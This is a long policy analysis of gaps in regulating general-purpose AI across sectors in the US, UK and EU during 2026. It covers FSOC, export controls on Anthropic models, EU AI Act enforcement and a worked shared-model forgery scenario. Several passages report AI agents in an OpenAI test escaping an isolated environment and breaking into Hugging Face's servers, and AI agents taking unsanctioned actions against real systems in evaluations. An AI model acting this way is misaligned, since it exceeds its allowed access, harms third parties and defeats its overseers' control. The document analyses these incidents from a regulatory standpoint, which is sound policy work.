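Since 2025 the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) has taken a wider view of its job. In the letter that opens its *2025 Annual Report*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent notes that the Dodd-Frank Act does not define "financial stability". He argues that watching for weak firms and markets is necessary but not enough, because stability also depends on economic growth and on economic security, meaning secure production at home and reliable access to resources from abroad. When incomes rise, debts become easier to repay. Yet regulators usually assess the cost of each new rule separately and seldom look at the combined burden.

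The point about combined burdens is sound, and a council of regulators is a natural place to examine them. Bessent's wish for rules that encourage lending to "strategic sectors" is riskier, because steering many banks towards the same few industries creates the kind of common exposure that a stability council is meant to detect.

FSOC set up new groups on market resilience, household finances and AI, and started work on preparing for crises such as a cyberattack on a critical supplier. The AI Working Group is meant to look for ways AI can make finance more resilient and regulators more efficient, and for rules that hold back its adoption. It is also meant to monitor risks to financial stability from AI, including AI used outside finance, which may conflict with its task of encouraging adoption.

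Between March and May 2026, the Treasury and FSOC's staff held four roundtables on AI with financial firms, technology companies and regulators. At the end, Christina Skinner, the Treasury official responsible for FSOC, argued for the administration that outdated rules can make firms reluctant to innovate, and that this reluctance "in itself can become a source of financial stability risk" (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series*, 2026). The argument is strongest for cybersecurity, because a bank that cannot use AI for defence may face attackers who use it freely.

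The firms raised the kind of problems a council is supposed to solve. At the third roundtable, in April, several said that suppliers may start using AI tools without telling them, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury. They also described risks from their suppliers' own suppliers that were largely outside their control, and asked for more consistent incident-reporting rules across agencies. In July, FSOC's members heard a presentation on the working group and the roundtables, but the Treasury announced no decision on AI after that meeting.

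Concern about AI spans both parties and several agencies. Republicans and Democrats both raised it when Bessent testified to the House Financial Services Committee in September (Williams, 2026, *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing*). *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026) of AI, from November, was the fourth he had devoted entirely to AI in a year. Barr remains a governor of the Federal Reserve but no longer holds the supervision post. The Financial Stability Board has also warned about frontier AI.

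FSOC has taken on this wider agenda with almost no increase in its budget after inflation. Its secretariat and the office of its insurance expert had $6.9 million in the 2018 financial year, which paid for 14 full-time secretariat staff. The $9.3 million approved for 2027 is about 35 per cent more, but US prices have risen by roughly a third since 2018. Member agencies and the Office of Financial Research can do much of the analysis if their heads make it a priority.

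In December 2026 Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, and her colleague Brittany Pettersen wrote to FSOC before its meeting on the 10th. They complained that regulators had offered "remarkably little public analysis" of the risks from AI agents, even as large financial institutions were blocking outside agents from customers' accounts (House Financial Services Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Maxine Waters and Congresswoman Brittany Pettersen Urge Immediate FSOC Action*, 2026). They wanted the working group to focus on risks such as dependence on a few AI providers, firms acting alike because they use similar models, and AI companies financing one another. They asked FSOC and its member agencies to reply in writing by 22 December.

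The letter is partisan, and its claim that FSOC is moving away from treating AI as a risk is too strong, since the working group's official task includes monitoring AI risks. The complaint about published analysis is stronger. The Treasury's accounts of the roundtables list participants' requests but do not estimate how many banks rely on the same model or what would happen if it failed. Waters and Pettersen also asked about designations, which would do little about AI providers because those providers are not financial companies.

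## Where general-purpose AI falls outside sector regulators

A bank regulator can tell a bank to stop using an AI model, and a medicines regulator can refuse to approve a medical device that contains one. Neither can normally order the company that built the model to change it, even when firms in several sectors rely on it.

This matters because knowledge about a model is divided in much the same way. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) examine what each party in a model's supply chain knows. The developer knows the model's limits and how it tends to fail, but not what customers will do with it. The bank or hospital that uses it knows the task but may never hear about the limits. Companies in between adapt the model for a particular trade, often with less technical skill than the developer. Commercial secrecy keeps some warnings from reaching users.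 Other risks arise only when several companies' products work together, so nobody could have passed on a warning.

Regulators usually assume that the firm they hold responsible can foresee a risk and control it. Reed and colleagues argue that this assumption holds less and less for AI agents, which take a goal from a user and then choose and carry out the steps themselves. In three cases in 2026, the danger began even further from the regulated firm, with models that developers were still testing or had chosen not to release.

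### A model that Anthropic held back

On 7 April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. In tests the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to a small group of companies, including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and CrowdStrike, so they could repair such flaws before attackers found them.

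Anthropic had already consulted the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and briefed senior officials. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of five large banks and warned them. The meeting produced no rules and no written record. The Yale Journal on Regulation article, by a master's student at Cornell Law School, points out that energy and health care companies depend on much of the same software. It proposes that the agencies include them in future briefings and give everyone who attends a written summary. That would help, but regulators would still be passing on whatever the developer chose to tell them.

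Authorities elsewhere had even less information. Reuters (2026) reported that British financial regulators held urgent talks with the government's cybersecurity agency. In May the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury told financial firms to find and repair flaws faster, in a statement that they said introduced no new expectations. The statement is addressed to the firms that attackers might target and contains no requests to AI developers. Frank Elderson, a senior bank supervisor at the European Central Bank, said that banks in the euro area had no access to Mythos and that this was "not an excuse for inaction", according to Aaj News' *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). Meanwhile, large US banks with early access were hurrying to fix the weaknesses Mythos had found.

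The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The White House had no licensing law for AI models to rely on. In June the Commerce Department turned to export controls, ordering Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

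Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the legal basis for the Commerce Department's order is doubtful. The department had said for years that using software remotely does not count as exporting it, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access. The order also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied to foreigners from every country. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Two weeks after the order, the department exempted certain trusted organisations that wanted to use Mythos 5.

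The government had reason to worry because researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. Outsiders could not judge the dispute because the government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) concludes that without broader AI safety rules, the department may only be able to issue private orders to one company at a time.

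The shutdown was also a small case of common exposure, because every customer lost the same two models at once. The models were only days old, so few services can have depended on them. A similar order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for two years could do a lot of harm, and the Commerce Department is not responsible for keeping hospitals or banks running.

### A break-in from inside a test

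In July, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents when they escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It knew the attacker was automated but did not name OpenAI. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the attacker was its own system. According to CyberScoop's account of OpenAI's later technical report, the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier.

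No regulator seems to have known about the break-in before the companies did. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. But an official from that office told legislators in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The law defines such incidents mainly by death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe, so a serious break-in that hurts nobody can fall outside it. The Institute for Law & AI called it "far from clear" whether the incident triggered the reporting laws of California, New York or Illinois. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

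The officials who acted were state attorneys general, who enforce general law rather than the rules of one industry. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI in August, and the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a subpoena. California sued on 16 November. As Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. It calls this a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms the public, and wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI says that every major AI developer has identified the same problem, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

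A lawsuit like this spares a state from having to show which industry the harm belongs to. But California sued four months after the break-in, and a judge who ruled in its favor would have to supervise technical safeguards without an agency's staff. The court has not yet decided whether the nuisance claim is sound.

### Weaknesses in encryption

The third case, announced on 5 December, may affect more sectors than either of the others. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They informed the US government before the public, did not name the affected algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer US standards,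 designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected.

Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to switch to those standards faster. Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from the US government and confirmed it was real, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

The companies seem to have handled this responsibly, but government depended heavily on their cooperation. They probably had no legal duty to report a mathematical discovery, and a developer with different priorities might have published it or kept quiet. Almost every organisation that uses a computer also needs to replace its encryption. A bank regulator can set a deadline for banks and a health department for hospitals, but a hospital that meets its deadline still cannot exchange records securely with an insurer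 that has missed its own.

| | Who knew first | Who had power over the developer | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos | Anthropic, then CISA and senior officials | No sector regulator; the Commerce Department, on disputed grounds | Anthropic limited access; financial authorities warned banks; Commerce imposed export controls |
| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face saw the attack; OpenAI traced it to its own agents | State attorneys general, through the courts | Both companies disclosed it; states investigated and California sued |
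| Weak encryption | Anthropic and OpenAI, then the US government | No agency with clear power over the research | The companies withheld details; security agencies urged a faster switch |

In all three cases, the developer held the crucial information. Regulators learned of it early when the developer chose to tell them, as with Mythos and the encryption flaws.

### A financial body asks for safer releases

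The financial authorities' most direct attempt to deal with the source of the danger was a letter that Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), sent to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors on 31 August. The summary of FSB (2026) describes cyber risk as the most immediate concern about frontier AI. Bailey asked governments, as a priority, to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment". Pinsent Masons quotes his complaint that "many jurisdictions do not have the protocols in place" to manage how developers build and release such models.

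The FSB has no power to decide when a developer may release a model, and neither, generally, do the financial authorities that belong to it. The press release adds only that the FSB is looking at what it can do "within its mandate and expertise". Its earlier work on AI had stayed within those limits. In June it proposed twelve practices for financial firms that adopt AI, which the campaign group Better Markets criticised as a non-binding "menu". The FSB had not designed them for the risks of frontier models, according to RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions*, though some would help.

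Like the hospital regulator in the earlier payments example, Bailey had no power to order a safeguard that would benefit his sector. The letter was still a reasonable step, because finance ministers belong to governments that can pass laws on AI.

The other half of the letter concerns matters the FSB's members can control. Bailey asked financial firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms", according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*. He also wanted them to be able to rebuild their systems from blank machines. Britain's National Risk Register describes a similar worst case, in which an attack on financial infrastructure overwrites data on hard drives and restoring the systems could take years. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026), Bailey was also concerned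 that AI companies and large cloud providers are investing in one another, which could spread losses between markets. Financial authorities can investigate that risk without new powers.

### How far Britain can reach through banks' suppliers

Britain has gone further than most countries in giving financial regulators power over companies outside finance. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority can then make rules for the supplier, demand information and give it directions. The supplier must test how it would cope with severe disruption and report serious incidents. If it breaks the rules, the regulators can censure it publicly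 or restrict its services to financial firms, although a ban would also hurt the banks that depend on the supplier.

This repairs a weakness that the CrowdStrike outage exposed, since the regulators no longer have to act entirely through the banks. It may also apply to AI indirectly. The four suppliers designated so far, including Amazon, all sell AI services through their clouds. If a bank uses another developer's model through Amazon, regulators can ask Amazon how it would cope if the model became unavailable.

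However, Britain designed the regime for interruptions to a service. It could help banks prepare for a sudden shutdown like the one in June, but it would do little to protect them from an attacker using a model that works without interruption. A developer with no customers in finance could release a model that lets criminals break into every bank in London, and the developer still would not meet the test for designation because banks would not be using its services. The regime also does not cover what a developer does in its own laboratory, where the attack on Hugging Face began.

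A regime that covers only finance leaves other sectors to make their own arrangements. If one AI developer supplied banks, hospitals and power companies, and each sector's regulator gained similar powers, the developer might face three sets of tests and three deadlines for reporting the same fault. This could still be better than having no overseer, but no regulator would be responsible for checking whether the developer could restore service to all three sectors at once.

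### Two European lists of dangers

European Union law does regulate some AI developers directly, and uses the term "systemic risk" to decide which ones. Article 3(65) of the AI Act covers a risk that meets three conditions:

- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on matters such as health, safety, security or fundamental rights.
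- It can spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the models.

The EU AI Act classifies general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities as posing systemic risk. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risk, while developers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties, mainly concerning transparency and copyright.

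Hacker and colleagues argue that the word "specific" ties systemic risk too closely to the most advanced models. They consider three ways to read it. If a category of danger, such as help with cyberattacks, has to be unique to the newest models, almost nothing qualifies, because older models pose some danger of the same kind. If the danger only has to come from an ability the newest models have, almost everything qualifies, including mistakes in ordinary text. They would prefer a reading that broad, but conclude that the Act most likely supports the third, under which a danger qualifies only if the newest models make it significantly greater than older models do.

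Suppose an advanced model helps with 10 million decisions a year and gives a harmful answer in 1 per cent of them, while an older, cheaper model helps with 100 million and gives a harmful answer in 3 per cent. The older model gives 3 million harmful answers a year and the advanced one 100,000. On this reading, the Act's definition would exclude the older model's greater harm because it is not specific to advanced capabilities. A model can also lose its status under the Act when competitors overtake it, even if just as many people still use it.

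Hacker and colleagues base their own account of systemic risk on four criteria drawn from finance and other fields: large scale, collective harm, possible irreversibility and complex interactions. They distinguish four levels at which such a risk can arise.

| Level | How the risk arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many services rely on one model | The same bias affects hiring, lending and content moderation |
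| Several models | Models with similar data or designs fail together | Trading systems from different suppliers all sell at once |
| Model and platform | A large platform spreads or amplifies what a model produces | Grok, a chatbot on the social network X, produced sexual images of people without their consent |
| Model and institution | A public body or firm builds a model into important decisions | Police forces use predictions based on biased records |

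Overlap in developers' training data is easy to overlook. A regulator might encourage banks to use several AI developers so that the banks don't all fail together, but this achieves less if the developers trained their models on much the same text.

Hacker and colleagues prefer the approach of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Instead of defining systemic risk, the Act lists four kinds of danger that these companies must assess: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, children or people's physical and mental well-being. The Act covers a platform however old its technology is, and does not require the platform to have a separate effect on the market.

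The Digital Services Act's list of systemic risks applies to a general-purpose model only when a large platform or search engine has built it in. In that case, the AI Act presumes that complying with the Digital Services Act is enough, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Hacker and colleagues therefore want the model and the platform assessed together, because a recommendation system can show millions of people a harmful answer that only one person would otherwise have seen.

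The paper's criticism of "most advanced" is right about widely used older models, but the events of 2026 support the AI Act's drafters more than the paper acknowledges. Mythos, OpenAI's escaped agents and the models that found the encryption flaws were all at or near the frontier. A code of practice accompanying the Act names four risks for developers to address, and two of them, offensive hacking and loss of control, describe the first two cases fairly well. The paper's proposal to separate the definition from the threshold for duties would keep this advantage, because legislators could define systemic risk broadly and still impose the heaviest duties on only a few developers.

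A definition of systemic risk can be too broad. Hacker and colleagues classify large-scale discrimination, false information and environmental damage from AI as systemic. All three can be very serious, but if systemic risk means that a whole system stops working, most cases of discrimination do not qualify. The Digital Services Act's list of systemic risks has the same problem. A regulator using such a broad definition would struggle to decide which danger to tackle first.

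Both laws are also poorly suited to ordinary outages. If a popular model went offline and thousands of services stopped working, the harm would come from their dependence on the model and have little to do with how advanced it was.

### The case for leaving AI to sector regulators

Many people reasonably object to this argument. A model on a server harms nobody until somebody uses it, and whether a use is safe depends on details that sector regulators know best. An AI system that is wrong once in 200 times might be excellent for sorting customer complaints and unacceptable for calculating doses. An AI agency would need to learn medicine, banking and power engineering to tell the difference. The existing regulators also already have inspectors and legal powers.

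Reed and colleagues accept much of this. They would keep the regulated user primarily responsible and give developers and other suppliers duties in proportion to what each knows and can control. This is sensible in principle, but in practice someone must be able to establish what each company knew.

Rules for one sector can also push activity elsewhere. The Bank Policy Institute and the Institute of International Bankers, two trade groups, warned the Financial Stability Board that strict expectations for banks alone could shift AI use to less regulated competitors. Both groups have an interest in lighter rules, but their argument also supports regulating the developer, because those rules would apply to a model whether a bank or a less regulated lender used it.

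The events of 2026 show that harm from the use of AI models sometimes falls outside every regulator's oversight. Sector regulators supervise banks and hospitals, but not the person who uses a model to attack a bank. In the Hugging Face case, one of the models involved was an unreleased OpenAI model. Sector regulators were still useful in April, because they could press banks to repair their systems.

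### A hundred agents built on one model

The sector approach faces a harder test when every user is a regulated firm that follows the rules. Suppose 100 firms in banking, energy and health care use agents to check payment requests, and each agent has a 1 per cent chance of being fooled by a forged request. If the agents' mistakes are independent, a forgery sent to all 100 firms fools one of them on average, and the chance that it fools ten or more is about one in 13 million.

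Now suppose all the agents run on the same model, and only the model determines whether a forgery works. One forgery in 100 then fools every firm, and the others fool none. A regulator that tests one firm's agent with 1,000 forgeries will find about ten mistakes whether or not the firms share a model. As with the shared supplier in the earlier calculation, each regulator correctly reports a risk of 1 per cent.

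Real agents would be less alike, because firms give them different instructions and limits. But even if only a tenth of the risk comes from the shared model, one forgery in 1,000 fools all 100 firms. That is roughly 13,000 times as likely as ten or more firms being fooled independently. An attacker can also improve on these odds by testing forgeries on his own copy of the agent until one works, then sending that one to every firm.

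Sector regulators could detect the problem if they all used the same 1,000 forgeries and compared which ones succeeded, not just how many. They could also limit the damage without knowing anything about the model, for instance by requiring a person to approve large payments. A bank regulator is much better placed than a developer to decide what counts as large.

The developer may be able to fix the shared weakness once for all 100 firms, while each firm can only add its own protections. A later update could also bring the weakness back. Each regulator can tell its firms to ask the developer for a fix, but none can order the developer to make one or to tell the other two sectors what it has found.

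## How Britain, the European Union and the United States divide AI oversight

Britain, the European Union and the United States differ in whether anyone can order a developer to fix a weakness that many firms share. At the end of 2026, the European Union has an office with legal power over developers, Britain has an institute that tests models but cannot give orders, and the United States relies mainly on developers' consent.

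| | Britain | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the whole? | Nobody; the AI Security Institute sees the models that developers submit | The AI Office for models; nobody for all their uses | Nobody; federal testers see what developers choose to show them |
| Who can act on the developer? | Existing regulators, each on its own subject | The AI Office | States under their own laws; the Commerce Department through export controls, on disputed grounds |
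| Who must share information? | Developers need not share models with the Institute | Developers with the AI Office, and the AI Office with national authorities that ask | Nobody under the federal scheme; some developers under state laws |
| Who settles conflicts? | Ministers and courts | The Commission on models, subject to the courts; a Board advises | The White House between federal agencies; Congress and courts between federal and state law |

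### Britain relies on its existing regulators

Britain has no general AI law. In a 2023 white paper, the government set out five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. The principles are not law, so a regulator can act on them only with powers it already has.

In their 2026 survey of Britain and nineteen other jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found twelve binding British provisions relevant to general-purpose AI. All twelve are in two laws, one on online safety and one on crime and policing, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

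British public bodies do more to watch AI risks than to control them. The survey found ten provisions under which a British authority takes responsibility for assessing such risks, about a third of all such provisions in the sample. In one, the Competition and Markets Authority undertakes to monitor partnerships between companies in the market for large AI models.

The AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, has the best view of the models themselves. It tests what they can do, tries to get round their safeguards and measures how much they would help someone do harm. In July 2026 it reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people nineteen times across ten evaluation runs. A bank supervisor who looks only at the products banks use would probably never see such behaviour.

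However, the Institute has no legal mandate, as Schwab and colleagues point out. It tests the models that companies choose to submit, and it cannot force companies to change them. This may not matter much when a fix is easy, because a private warning will probably be enough, but it matters more when a fix would delay a launch by months.

### What the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum has produced

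Britain coordinates its regulators on digital matters mainly through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), formed in 2020. Its four members are the Competition and Markets Authority; the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA); the Information Commissioner's Office, which handles data protection; and Ofcom, which handles communications and online safety.

The forum's most relevant work concerns AI agents. It ran a pilot service that gave businesses informal advice from several regulators at once. In October 2025 it launched a successor, described in the DRCF's *Thematic Innovation Hub*, through which it asked companies for their views on agents and invited them to two-hour roundtables in London and Edinburgh.

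In March 2026 the four regulators published a joint paper, *The Future of Agentic AI*. According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, one agent can trigger duties under data protection, competition, financial services and online safety law at the same time, which exposes gaps in rules written for single sectors. An agent that compares insurance policies, buys one and passes on the customer's medical details could easily concern three of the four regulators.

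The paper does not set policy, as PPC Land notes. All four DRCF members hold that existing law already applies to agents, according to Ashurst's *DRCF*. It does apply to an insurer, for example, which has to obey financial and data protection law, but those laws may not reach a developer whose model caused the insurer's mistake.

In its workplan for 2026/27, the DRCF (2026) promised research into consumers' attitudes to AI risks, a review of the regulatory measures for managing those risks, and a Research Lab to coordinate its members' research. The review could be valuable if it identifies risks that no member covers.

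The forum cannot give its members orders, and joining it does not oblige a regulator to share what it knows about a model. That makes it much weaker than the Financial Policy Committee, which can direct two regulators to act.

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's membership is too narrow for many cross-domain risks. If the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that forged payment requests could fool a model, it could warn the other three members, but none of them oversees patient safety or the electricity supply. The FCA would have to contact the health and energy regulators separately. A minister could settle a dispute over who should act.

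### A European office with power over developers

Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models, while national authorities oversee most of the systems that companies build on them. Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to enforce the rules for developers of general-purpose models, so 27 countries do not each have to investigate the same model.

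The rules for developers began to apply in August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the Office's powers escalate. It can first demand documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough, or if the Act's panel of independent experts raises an alert about a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to comply, to reduce the risk or, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

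The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, that is €3 billion.

These powers are useful when many firms share a weakness, because one order to the developer could protect all of them. But the Office would probably have to show that the model posed a systemic risk as the Act defines it. For other general-purpose models, it can enforce only the Act's lighter duties, mainly on transparency and copyright.

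The Office also needs people who can judge a developer's answers. In May, Christoph described the unit responsible for models with systemic risk as small, and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cited a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. By August the Office had appointed a lead scientific adviser, and the 60-member expert panel had held its first meeting, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Outside experts can help interpret a difficult test, but they cannot replace staff who follow a developer week by week.

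Four months of enforcement are too few to show how the AI Office will use its powers. Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. If the Office has fined nobody by the middle of 2027, that will not be enough to show it is weak.

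The Office's authority over a developer's internal work is less clear. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test.

### Many authorities for the uses of one model

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The rules for stand-alone systems, such as those that assess credit or help run critical infrastructure, will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The rules for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices will start to apply in 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also lists new prohibited uses among the changes, so the amendment tightened some rules too.

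The AI Office can therefore enforce duties on a developer for sixteen months before the Act's main rules apply to a bank that uses the developer's model to assess loans. During that time, the bank still answers to its financial supervisor under existing law, and the Act's bans on especially harmful practices already apply.

The amendment also gave the AI Office more responsibility for uses of AI. Under the revised *Article 75*, the Office is "exclusively competent" for certain AI systems, mainly those from the same company or group that built the underlying model and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including systems under product-safety law and those that financial institutions, police forces or courts use.

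One model can have several overseers. If its developer sells it as a chatbot, the EU's AI Office oversees both the model and the chatbot. If a bank uses the same model to assess loans, the AI Office oversees the model and a financial supervisor oversees the use. If a manufacturer puts the model into a medical device, a national product-safety authority oversees the device.

The number of national authorities involved is unclear. The European Commission gave no figure when it announced the start of enforcement. It said effective enforcement would depend on member states properly designating their authorities and giving them enough resources, which suggests that some had not yet done so.

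The Act requires each of the 27 member states to have at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems on sale or in use. The total is probably much higher than 27, because a state can divide this work among its sector regulators. In the Netherlands, eight authorities took part in a joint AI and algorithms chamber created in 2023. If every member state involved as many, the total would be 216.

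Article 88 lets a national market surveillance authority ask the Commission to use its powers over a model's developer. An authority that is investigating a high-risk system and cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model can also ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. This rule comes from the Act's original text, as reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm.

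The rule goes further than the British forum, whose members have no comparable duty to share. But 30 days is a long time during a cyberattack, and the rule helps only an authority that already suspects the model. A hospital regulator would not know to ask about a weakness that only bank supervisors had noticed.

Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but Schwab and colleagues note that the Act sets no number of days. The Act also creates no binding duty to report near misses, which can often alert a regulator to a danger before it causes harm.

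The European AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, is meant to keep national authorities consistent. It can advise and make recommendations, but it cannot overrule the Commission or a national authority. Its members represent countries rather than sectors, so a country that sends an official from its digital ministry may have nobody on the board who supervises hospitals. The Act requires each government to help its own authorities coordinate but mostly lets it decide how.

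### Voluntary access in the United States

The United States leaves AI oversight to existing agencies. In its March 2026 National Policy Framework for AI, the White House advised Congress against creating a new federal rulemaking body for the technology. Agencies can still apply the laws they already enforce, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medical devices.

The US government's main civilian body for testing AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Earlier agreements gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These agreements did not include every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests.

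On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on frontier AI and cybersecurity. He had pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it could make US companies less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The text, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives most of the work to security agencies and the Treasury:

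- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified test of their cyber capabilities.
- Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners.
- The Treasury sets up a clearinghouse in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can work with the government to find software flaws and coordinate repairs.
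- The cybersecurity agency CISA helps operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get defensive tools.

The clearinghouse is the most promising part for cross-domain risk, since it can bring together operators from different sectors that depend on the same software. It would have been a natural place to deal with the flaws that Anthropic's Mythos found in April. It is less clear whether the clearinghouse could handle a weakness in an AI model itself, such as a tendency to accept forged requests. It can coordinate repairs but has no power to require them. It may also be short of money. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury did not specifically request any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

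The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could miss dangers if major developers stay away, the government defines covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short. Suppose ten new models in a year have a dangerous cyber capability, and the government would detect it in 80 per cent of those it examined. It would find eight if every developer took part, but between five and six if a developer responsible for three of the ten stayed away. The unexamined models might also be the most worrying, because a developer with something to hide has the most reason to stay away.

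The NSA's test also covers only cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model that matters mainly because many firms depend on it. An accord reached in September 2026 was voluntary too.

### When the government did not wait for consent

Ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers. Anthropic said the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and the company restored worldwide access to Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

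The episode could strengthen or weaken the voluntary scheme. Some developers may show the government their models early to avoid a sudden order, while others may hold back for fear of provoking one. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance. The effect probably depends on how predictable the government becomes. Cautious developers would have more reason to cooperate if the government published its test and gave them a right of reply than if it sent an unexplained letter.

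State laws on frontier models fill part of the gap, but Pillsbury describes growing tension between the states and the federal government. The Justice Department has intervened in the developer xAI's lawsuit challenging a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Only the courts or Congress can finally settle such conflicts, whereas the White House can usually settle disputes between federal departments.

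The executive order does not require any agency to combine what the NSA learns about a model with what bank, hospital and energy regulators learn about its use. A bank regulator that discovered the forged-request weakness could tell the clearinghouse, but the order does not require it to.

### How common these gaps are

Most of the jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues surveyed look more like Britain than like the EU. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the researchers searched official sources in twenty jurisdictions for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They counted France and Germany separately from the EU. When a complete search found nothing, they recorded a confirmed absence. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

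A review of 101 documents, ranging from laws to national strategies and unpassed bills, found 382 relevant provisions. Only 85 of these, or 22 per cent, were binding and in force, and 44 of those came from the EU and Brazil.

| What the survey counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Jurisdictions active in at least three of the four areas | 16 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with more than one provision in every area | 5 of 20 |
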